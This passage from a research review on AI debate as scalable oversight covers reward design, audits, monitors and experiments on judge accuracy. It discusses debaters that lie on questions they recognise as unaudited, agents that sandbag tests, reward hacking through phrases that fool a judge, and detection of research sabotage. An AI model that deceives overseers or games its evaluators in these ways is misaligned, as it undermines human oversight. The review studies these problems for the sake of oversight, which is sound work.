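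The theorem about circuits makes the strong assumption that the debaters are all-powerful, so Bob always finds the wrong gate if there is one. Without that assumption, AND and XOR become difficult again. Li and colleagues also have Alice break her claim into sub-claims and commit to whether each is true, but their debaters have limited computing power. Bob wins outright if he can show that a small error in the sub-claims would change her conclusion. An AND of many sub-claims that Alice says are all true fails this test, because one false sub-claim would overturn the conclusion. An XOR fails it whatever the values are. In either case, Alice can use their protocol only if she finds another argument for the same answer that small errors would not overturn.

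## Whether to reward debaters for truth or for the judge's approval

The models so far use an approval reward, meaning that a debater's payoff depends on what the judge believes or decides at the end of the debate. A truth reward depends on whether the debater's answer is correct, so someone has to know the correct answer, and when someone does, there is little need for debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that if its target tasks had labels, meaning known correct answers, developers would train on them. Most of those tasks, which include summarising long documents, open-ended research and questions of value, have no labels. That leaves the approval reward, which reinforces whatever persuades the judge.

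Irving and colleagues gave this worry its own heading in the 2018 paper: "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They replied that ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions, so the problem isn't unique to debate. That is true, but we still need a reason to expect that convincing answers in a debate will be true.

### When the two rewards agree

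In the approval game, two equally skilled debaters each choose an answer. W(t, l) is the probability that the judge sides with the true answer t over a false answer l when both debaters argue as well as they can. If W(t, l) is above 1/2 for every false answer l, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the true answer. A debater who sometimes gives a false answer wins less than half the time against a truthful opponent, and would win half the time by always giving the true one. If W(t, l) is below 1/2 for even one false answer, two truthful debaters are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by switching to that false answer.

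Rewarding debaters for the judge's approval encourages the same behaviour as rewarding them for truth if the honest side wins when both debaters argue as well as possible. A judge who usually picks the honest side when the debaters are mediocre may not do so once training has improved them.

The condition also has to hold question by question. If the truth wins on 90% of questions and some lie wins on the other 10%, debaters who can tell the questions apart will lie on that 10%. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raises a similar concern about theoretical guarantees in its research agenda. A guarantee typically allows a small rate of failure, and learning theory treats the failures as randomly distributed, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to choose where the failures occur. The team also warns that honesty can be intractably harder than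 deception in some debate games, because a liar can hide a flaw in an argument too long for anyone to search.

### Paying for the truth some of the time

A developer who has correct answers to some questions can use them to audit a share of the debates. The following game illustrates this with invented numbers. Two debaters each choose between the truth and the same lie. When they disagree, the judge prefers the lie 60% of the time. When they agree, each wins half the time. The winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 0. In a randomly chosen share α of debates, the developer ignores the judge and decides the winner using a known correct answer, so a truthful debater always beats a liar. Debaters who give the same answer still each win half the time. The debaters can't tell which debates are audited. The table gives a debater's expected payoff.

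| | Opponent tells the truth | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.6α |
| Lie | 0.6(1 − α) | 0.5 |

Against a truthful opponent, lying is the better choice when 0.6(1 − α) > 0.5, or when the audit rate α is below 1/6. The threshold is the same against a liar. Lying is therefore a dominant strategy without audits, and honesty becomes dominant when more than one debate in six is audited.

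If the judge prefers the lie with probability q, a debater does better by being honest only when α is above 1 − 1/(2q). This threshold is 1/3 if the judge prefers the lie three times in four, and 1/2 if the judge always prefers it.

Scaling up the payoffs in audited debates can replace some of the audits. A debater gains 0.1 by lying in an ordinary debate and loses 0.5 by lying in an audited one. If the payoffs in audited debates are multiplied by k, the share of debates that must be audited to deter lying falls to 1/(1 + 5k), or about 2% when k = 10. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that larger rewards for AI agents need not cost any money, unlike larger wages for people. However, rare and very large rewards tend to make training unstable, which the game does not model.

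Audits work much less well if the debaters can recognise the audited questions. Debaters who always recognise them will tell the truth on those questions and lie on the rest, so the developer will see perfect honesty on every question she can check. Neither more audits nor higher stakes will change what the debaters do on the remaining questions.

Audits are much less effective if debaters can recognize audited questions, even imperfectly. Suppose the debaters have a rough test that flags 80% of audited questions and 10% of the others. On an unflagged question, the odds of an audit are 0.2/0.9 of the overall odds. Keeping the debaters honest on those questions takes an overall audit rate of about 47%, compared with 17% without the test.

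Debaters may easily recognise audited questions, because questions with known answers tend to be of certain kinds, such as exam problems. Bergemann and colleagues note that an AI agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested can help to discipline it, and that this uncertainty depends on how realistic the test is. The most realistic audit would draw questions at random from those people actually ask and pay experts to settle them, but experts can't settle the questions that most need debate.

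### Turning the judge's view into a payoff

A designer who rewards debaters for the judge's approval still has to decide how to turn the judge's view into a number. The table compares four rules, where p is the probability the judge ends up assigning to the debater's answer.

| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stated probability, p | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
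| Logarithmic score, log₂ p | −3.32 | −1.32 | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| Brier score, −2(1 − p)² | −1.62 | −0.72 | −0.32 | −0.02 |

Irving and colleagues chose the first rule and noted a drawback it shares with Go, where a player who is behind starts risky fights because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. Suppose a debater can keep the judge's stated probability in its favor at 0.4, or can try a misleading argument that raises it to 0.6 one time in four and lowers it to 0.1 otherwise. If only winning counts, the gamble is worth 0.25 and the safe option 0. If the payoff is the judge's stated probability, the gamble is worth 0.225 and the safe option 0.4. Irving and colleagues suggest letting the judge award Alice any score from −1 to 1 and giving Bob its negative. This would discourage such gambles, but it requires more of the judge. It could also discourage a losing debater from searching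 for a sound but subtle argument.

If the judge is a model, the designer can approximate its stated probability by sampling several verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses eight. If six favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

The logarithmic and Brier scores come from forecasting, where they are called proper scoring rules because a forecaster paid according to them does best by reporting her real belief. But this property requires a known outcome, and it applies to whoever states the probability. In a debate, the judge states the probability, and each debater receives the score that would be due if that debater's answer were true. The rule therefore gives debaters no special reason to be honest. All four rules reward a higher p and differ mainly in how they treat risk. The logarithmic score penalizes gambles the most, since it has no lower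 limit as p approaches 0.

Instructions to the judge can also shape the payoff. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward whoever gave the most "true, useful information". This still rewards approval, because it depends on what the judge believes is true and useful, but the instruction can change which tactics win. In their version, a debater doesn't have to answer every point, unlike in competitive debate, and can win by showing that one of the opponent's points was misleading, even if this leaves the original question open. Irving and colleagues admit that judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be inclined to believe Bob. When an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, Bob must also state his confidence in each piece, and Alice can attack a weak piece only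 if he overstated his confidence in it.

The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* has a narrower instruction, to decide whether Alice's final answer is correct. If Alice's reasoning contains a mistake, Bob can point to it, but the answer may still be right, so the judge has to work out independently whether it is. This removes much of the appeal of debate, which was that the judge would only need to check one disputed step.

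### Choosing a side and admitting ignorance

In the 2018 protocol, debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Many experiments instead assign opposite answers, as Irving and colleagues did with the digits. This is a good way to measure whether the debater with the true answer wins, because the judge always hears both sides. The drawback for training is that one debater in every pair earns its reward by defending a falsehood and gets better at doing so.

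Some arrangements fall in between. In the open debates of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, one debater defends the answer it would have given without a debate, and the other has to oppose it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lets Alice answer freely but always rewards Bob for the votes she loses, so he gains by attacking even correct answers. A designer with labels could instead reward Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. When the same researchers tried this, Bob improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was noisy and hard to sway. A designer without labels could give Bob some reward for conceding, but the game would then no longer be zero-sum.

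The argument for free choice is stronger if models argue better for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) finds that they do, and presents this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But if both debaters hold the same false belief, the same effect would give the wrong answer an advantage.

Some questions are too hard for a debate to settle, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who says so and can defend the claim. Their example is a debate about a board game, limited to 100 moves. Alice claims that the position would take longer than that to resolve, and she and Bob play on. Bob wins if he can finish the game within the limit, and otherwise Alice has proved her claim.

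The right reward is less clear when the judge says "I don't know". One option is to split it. In the audit illustration, the judge chose the lie in 60 of every 100 disagreements. If she instead abstains in 30 of them, including 25 in which she would have chosen the lie, the liar gets 35 wins and half of the 30 abstentions, for a total of 50, and lying no longer has an advantage. But splitting the reward also gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to confuse the judge. If an abstention instead counts as a loss for Alice, Bob only has to raise doubts. In the preliminary experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training with draws did no better than training without a critic.

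Irving and colleagues warn that the best strategy might be to argue that nobody can ever know anything. A developer would notice if debaters constantly pleaded ignorance, but she might not notice if a debater answered confidently when it should have admitted it didn't know.

### Combining labels with approval

The audit game rewards debaters for truth on some questions and for approval on the others. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines the two on every question. The prover is a language model that writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. The prover is rewarded for solutions that are correct and convincing when it plays the helpful role, and for ones that are wrong and convincing when it plays the sneaky role.

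Training runs in rounds. Each round first trains a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using labelled examples from earlier provers so that it learns from the sneaky provers' tricks. The round then trains a new prover against that verifier.

Let v be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Let q be 1 if the solution fits the role, meaning that it is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and 0 otherwise. In the formal game, the prover's reward r(v, q) has to meet two conditions:

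r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A helpful prover therefore can't make up for a wrong answer by being persuasive. Approval only decides between correct solutions.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, the Stackelberg equilibria in which the verifier leads are exactly the outcomes with perfect completeness and soundness. In these outcomes, the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write. Real language models can't represent every such function, and the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find the equilibrium.

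The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first condition. It compares a solution's score with the average for the same problem and role. A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is correct and −0.8 if it is wrong, and any solution at or below the average earns −1. A correct but unconvincing solution can therefore earn less than a convincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness strictly first, and training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths.

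For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on correctness alone. It became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. The mixed reward kept the helpful prover's solutions about as easy to check as they were before training, and its accuracy fell between those of the starting model and the prover trained on correctness alone. They call the lost accuracy a legibility tax and think it might shrink if one model solved the problem and another wrote up the solution.

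Another experiment rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval. Training continued until fewer than a fifth of the prover's answers were correct, and the verifier was then retrained on the results. Retraining made the verifier somewhat harder to fool. People's ability to judge the solutions did not change significantly, but that comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws.

If people need to follow the explanation as well as have the right answer, these results count against rewarding only truth, even where labels exist. They are weaker evidence about debate, because the verifier sees one solution at a time and nobody rebuts it, as in consultancy. The method also requires a label for every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that legibility learned on labelled problems might carry over to fields without labels, but they trained on a single dataset and did not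 test this. The audit game gives less reason to expect such transfer, since its debaters treat every recognisable kind of question separately, though a trained model may not draw such fine distinctions.

### Measuring the incentive to be truthful

Most debate experiments report how often the judge reaches the right answer. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a training method, and propose the agent score difference:

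ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

Here p⊤ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. Suppose a truthful agent raises the judge's belief in its answer to 0.8, while a lying agent raises it only to 0.6. The difference is then log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29 (natural logarithms). If the agent's reward is the logarithm of the judge's belief, this is how much more reward it gets for telling the truth.

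Judge accuracy also depends on how often the agent lies. In this example, the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent is truthful and 0.4 when it lies. The average is 0.6 if the agent lies half the time and 0.78 if it lies 5% of the time, although the incentive to be truthful is the same in both cases.

The two measures can rank protocols in opposite orders. A judge who hears no arguments and gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 looks worse than the 0.78 above. But an agent rewarded for agreeing with that judge would have an agent score difference of log 0.7 − log 0.3 ≈ 0.85, a much stronger incentive than 0.29.

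Sudhir and colleagues use a protocol they call OpenTrust to illustrate the problem. The agent picks an answer, and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of maths problems, so this judge would be right more than 90% of the time. But the agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the agent would have scored just as well by arguing for a wrong answer. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as the agent, so p⊥ = 1 − p⊤, and judge accuracy and the agent score difference both reflect the same belief.

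How much a difference of 0.29 matters depends on how strongly the agent responds to incentives. Sudhir and colleagues model the probability that it tells the truth as

e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

where a smaller β means a stronger response. With the figures above, the agent is truthful 57% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 0.1.

The average score can be positive even if lying is rewarded more than honesty on some questions. For example, ninety questions at +0.5 and ten at −1 average +0.35, but a capable agent might learn to lie on those ten. Sudhir and colleagues suggest studying the worst cases as well as the average. Their measure also relies on prompting a model to lie, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might be better at lying.

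### An overseer with its own bias

The judge in these examples makes mistakes but has no preferences, whereas Bergemann and colleagues study an overseer that has them. In their general framework, the designer knows neither an AI agent's preferences nor its abilities. The agent can conceal an ability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test, but it can't fake one it lacks.

Their model of scalable oversight has a strong actor and a weak monitor. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the human's loss is the squared distance between θ and the action taken. The actor sees θ but prefers θ + b. The monitor prefers θ + w. It can't see θ, but it does know the actor's bias b, perhaps from reading the actor's reasoning. The human can give the monitor one of three kinds of authority:

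- Under approval, the monitor either lets the actor choose freely or imposes the default action of 1/2.
- With permissions, it decides which actions the actor may take.
- With rewards, it decides how much reward each action earns.

A monitor that controls the rewards can offer a reward of −2(b − w)a for each action a. This replaces the actor's bias with the monitor's own, so the actor chooses θ + w and the human's loss is w². The table shows the human's average loss under each kind of authority, calculated from the formulas of Bergemann and colleagues for a monitor with w = 0.1.

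| Actor's bias | Approval | Permissions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| b = 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

Greater control never hurts the monitor, but it can hurt the human. If the actor has no bias, the best monitor for the human is one that can only approve or reject. If the actor has a bias of 0.3 with some probability and is otherwise unbiased, approval is best while that probability is below about 9%, permissions are best between about 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above that. When the bias is 0.3, a monitor that can only approve or reject lets the actor choose freely, even though the default action would be better for the human, with a loss of only 0.083.

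The human can do better still by limiting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, each corresponding to a report b̂ of the actor's bias. For actions between 0 and 1, the reward is −2b̂a, which exactly cancels a bias of that size. Each schedule also offers rewards for two extreme actions far outside that range, set so that the actor takes one of them only when the report is wrong. A monitor that misreports the bias to move the action towards θ + w therefore risks an extreme action, from which it would lose more than it could gain by misreporting. Its best choice is to report accurately, and the actor then chooses θ. For this result, the human needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

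Reports must be accurate here, and an honest mistake triggers the same penalty as a false report. Suppose a monitor with w = 0.1 misreads b by 0.05, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and the extreme actions are 1.6 and −0.6. In the model, the human's average loss is then about 0.022 with the menu, compared with 0.0125 if the monitor can choose any rewards.

None of these rewards depends on θ, so nobody except the actor has to know the right action. They can avoid the choice between truth and approval because the actor already cares about θ and would choose θ + b if left alone. A debater that only wants to win would have no reason to consider θ if its reward ignored θ, so the link to the truth has to come from the opponent and the judge. The result is more relevant to models that are mostly truthful but have a known slant.

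### The case for each reward

The main argument for rewarding truth is that the reward doesn't depend on the judge's weaknesses, so on a labelled question a debater gains nothing by flattering or confusing the judge. The usual objection is that labels are scarce. Even with plentiful labels, a model could earn full reward with flawed reasoning, because a label normally covers only the final answer. Experiments by Kirchner and colleagues show that the reasoning may also become harder to follow. Defenders of truth rewards can reply that these are reasons to add approval as a second criterion, as the prover–verifier game does, not to replace truth with it.

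Approval can be rewarded on every question a judge is willing to decide, and it covers the explanation as well as the answer. The judge can also follow designed rules instead of going by overall impression. Heckett and Conitzer's rules, for example, favour the side with more arguments available. As that advantage grows, the judge's error can fall faster than any fixed inverse power of it if the debaters know each other's available arguments, but may fall only in inverse proportion if they don't.

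The strongest evidence against rewarding approval alone comes from people who support debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them, for example with word limits. It also predicts that the problem will be worse on subjective questions, where plausible and sound arguments are harder to tell apart. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved reward labels only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct answers.

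The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how often the honest side wins when both debaters play as well as possible, and a developer needs some labels to find out. In its main experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used its labels to measure the debaters but not to reward them. Labels used in the reward can't also serve as an independent test, so a developer with few labels has to divide them between the two purposes. Testing alone can require many labels. With 100 labelled debates between a truthful debater and a liar, the standard error on the judge's preference is about five percentage points, so a judge who prefers the lie 60% of the time would be only just distinguishable from one with no preference.

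## What experiments show about rewarding debaters for winning

An approval reward leads debaters to the truth only if the honest side usually wins, and since 2022 researchers have measured how often it does. In most of their studies, people or existing models debate, and the researchers compare the verdicts with known answers but do not train the debaters on the verdicts. In a few, they do train the debaters, which is closer to what Irving and colleagues proposed.

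### Debates about a hidden text

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one-turn and two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with strong human debaters, who quoted from a story hidden from the judge. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the mistakes in consultancies to consultants who obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong incentive to quote. Debate was no longer effective when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

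Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used newer models and made them more persuasive, mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several arguments and keeps the one that a judge model finds most convincing. After a debate, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had no help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often and half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer.

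The judge in these experiments could not see the document that settles the question. Debate can help such a judge by supplying quotations from the document, even if it doesn't improve the judge's reasoning. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can see the document. A person supervising a more capable AI will often have all the relevant material and still be unable to evaluate it, so experiments in which the judge sees everything are closer to the problem debate is meant to solve.

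### Removing the hidden information

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included maths, coding, logic, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the four judge models ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

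Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was assigned at random, but that is a weak baseline. A judge answering alone is harder to beat. On tasks with a hidden article, debate beat a lone judge who couldn't read the article, but not one who could. On tasks without hidden information, debate had little or no advantage over the lone judge.

The results were more encouraging when the models chose which answer to defend. Judges in open debate did slightly worse than judges in open consultancy when the model had chosen the correct answer, but much better when it had chosen a wrong one, which is a useful tradeoff in training.

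Sudhir and colleagues compared protocols by the agent score difference, the extra reward an agent gets for defending the true answer. They used 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The agents were three models from the Claude and DeepSeek families, two of which were also tested with a calculator that the judge lacked. One protocol, which they call propaganda, is a simplified form of RLHF in which the judge reads a single argument for one answer and states a probability.

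Debate gave agents the strongest incentive to be truthful. Propaganda did no better than giving the judge no arguments, and consultancy did worse than either. Unlike propaganda, consultancy lets the judge talk with the agent, so these conversations seem to have made the judge easier to mislead. Neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters spoke simultaneously made a significant difference. The problems may have been too easy for longer debates to help.

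As models improve, the gap in ability between them and their overseers may widen. Engels and colleagues studied this in 2025 using four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured the gap in Elo points, a rating based on who beats whom. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate of the four for the same gap, but that success declined in every game as the overseen system grew stronger. This is compatible with the finding that more persuasive debaters help the judge, because Khan and colleagues strengthened both sides of the debate, so the liar also faced a stronger opponent.

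### People as judges

People usually have some opinion of an AI before they read its answer. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and told them that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A protocol therefore has to make people more accurate than they would be if they simply accepted the model's answers, which experiments with randomly assigned consultants don't test.

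Two other studies measured what people believed before and after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. GPT-4o argued using scientific sources, and the judges could question it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, such as mirror life. They recruited 507 people across five experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued without privileged information. The table's sample sizes for Carro and colleagues are calculated from their percentages.

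| Study | Protocol | Sample | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 448 sessions | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 448 sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate's advantage came mainly from people with mainstream views. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions. Among sceptics, accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but that difference could be due to chance.

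The detailed results also show that lying lowers the chance of winning more in debate than in consultancy. When the sessions that Rahman and colleagues report separately are combined, consultants convinced the judge 84% of the time when defending the truth and 63% when defending a falsehood. In debate, the figures were 70% and 30%. A model rewarded for winning would thus lower its win rate by 40 percentage points by lying in a debate, but by only 21 in a consultancy.

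Debate's advantage is less clear if judge accuracy is the only measure. If a consultant chose the right answer more than about 70% of the time, and judges trusted it as much as they did here, consultancy would produce more correct verdicts than debate. Many current models would pass that threshold on questions of this kind. The case for debate is therefore stronger for training an honest model than for getting the best answer from a model that is already mostly honest.

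Carro and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement in the debate group's accuracy, but that group started unusually low, below 50%, and so had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final accuracy of 57.6% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The difference of about nine points between the two groups' final accuracies could also be due to chance.

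The same study suggests ways to get more accurate verdicts from human judges. When the researchers combined the judges' verdicts by majority vote, debate raised group accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of individual verdicts were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold, so a developer who used only those would discard most of the judgments she paid for.

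### Models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge millions of training debates, so the judge will usually be a model. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, with nothing hidden from it.

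The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. Macro-F1 penalises a judge who approves everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only about 41%. The last column of the table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over open consultancy.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
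|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two smallest gains are indistinguishable from zero, and the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs where debate helped, it lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points and barely changed how often the judge rejected correct ones. That is good for training, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model a mistake.

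The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. The first two rows have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 points, but very different gains. Elasky and colleagues point to two conditions that occurred together. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, treating the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. With five pairs, the experiment can't show which of the two conditions matters more.

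*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes the same result as a threshold in the judge's capability, above which debate helps. How often the judge can solve the task can't alone determine that threshold, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight and still benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved most of its programming problems and did not benefit.

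Carro and colleagues also had language models judge their debates. Each model read about 200 debates, covering 100 questions with the arguments in both orders, and answered the question before and after each debate.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
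| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so debate mainly gave them a skilled argument for the wrong answer. The accuracy of Gemma, the smallest judge in the table, fell to about chance. Consultancy was no safer than debate, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

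To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the same researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general view of the topic. Debate corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro best, but only raised its accuracy under a false view from 3.5% to 20.2%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are weak evidence about human judges, because a model instructed to believe something may be harder to persuade than a person who believes it.

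The newest result concerns a task that a developer might want to supervise in practice. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which the judge receives either the original code of an AI safety research project or a subtly sabotaged version, and has to tell which it is. People do poorly at this. The paper compared a lone model judge with a judge assisted by debate and found little or no benefit from debate.

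They had more success with many agents working in parallel, each investigating one narrowly defined kind of sabotage. This approach beat the lone judge by about 0.09 in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged project looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. That difference was within the noise, and the work is ongoing. The result counts against debate as an off-the-shelf detector, although the debaters had not been trained to find sabotage.

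These studies suggest that debate helps most when the judge can check an objection but would not have found it alone. Hiding a document from the judge puts almost any judge in this position, since checking a quotation is much easier than guessing what the story says. When nothing is hidden, a strong judge may already know the answer, and a very weak judge can't tell a sound objection from a bogus one.

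### Why good verdicts at run time are not enough

The debaters in the studies above had never trained against the judge. Such training searches for whatever the judge rewards, including tricks too rare to affect an ordinary test.

Suppose a model solves 70% of problems, and its judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The judge is right 87% of the time. Now suppose one wrong solution in a hundred contains a phrase that makes the judge approve it 95% of the time. This lowers the judge's accuracy by only about 0.2 points, which is too little to detect in a test on a few hundred questions. But a solution with the phrase earns an average reward of 0.95, while the model's ordinary solutions average 0.69. Training will therefore make the phrase more common, and the judge's accuracy will fall sharply as a result.

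Debate could prevent this if the opponent learned to point out the trick, but the opponent may find tricks too. The theory's guarantees apply only to debaters who have finished training and reached an equilibrium, so they don't cover the early stages. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals at run time made no difference to the judge, but they left open whether rebuttals would be valuable in training.

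The research group Arcadia Alignment has tried an intermediate method. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every solution-critique pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer submitted the best of N solutions by the judge's score and the critic chose its most damaging critique from several. A larger N means more pressure to win, so raising N pushes the outcome in the same direction as training would, without changing the model.

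The experiments used 28 difficult questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. On programming problems without a critic, choosing the judge's favourite solutions raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. A further round of rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

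Selecting the critic's best critiques made little difference on average. An ordinary critic with suitable instructions did about as well, and using one would mean debate needs much less compute. But selecting from 10 or 20 samples can only find behaviour that the model already shows fairly often. Selection also works on each question separately, so it can't show whether a trick learned on one question would carry over to others.

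### Training debaters to win

Radhakrishnan's early attempt to train language models on debates, in 2023, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported better results on questions from QuALITY about stories the judge could not read. The debaters learned from simulated debates against copies of themselves, and model judges became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to persuade the judge brought no such improvement. The result supports the idea that competition makes persuasive models more helpful to the judge. It doesn't show that rewarding a model for winning makes it choose the true answer, because the debaters were assigned their sides.

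*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this more directly. Alice writes a solution to a competition-style maths problem, Bob criticises it, and a weaker judge decides whether her answer is correct. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model is trained to play both Alice and Bob, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. The judge can solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the debating model can at the start of training, but the debating model soon overtakes it. In the baseline, the judge reads only Alice's solution.

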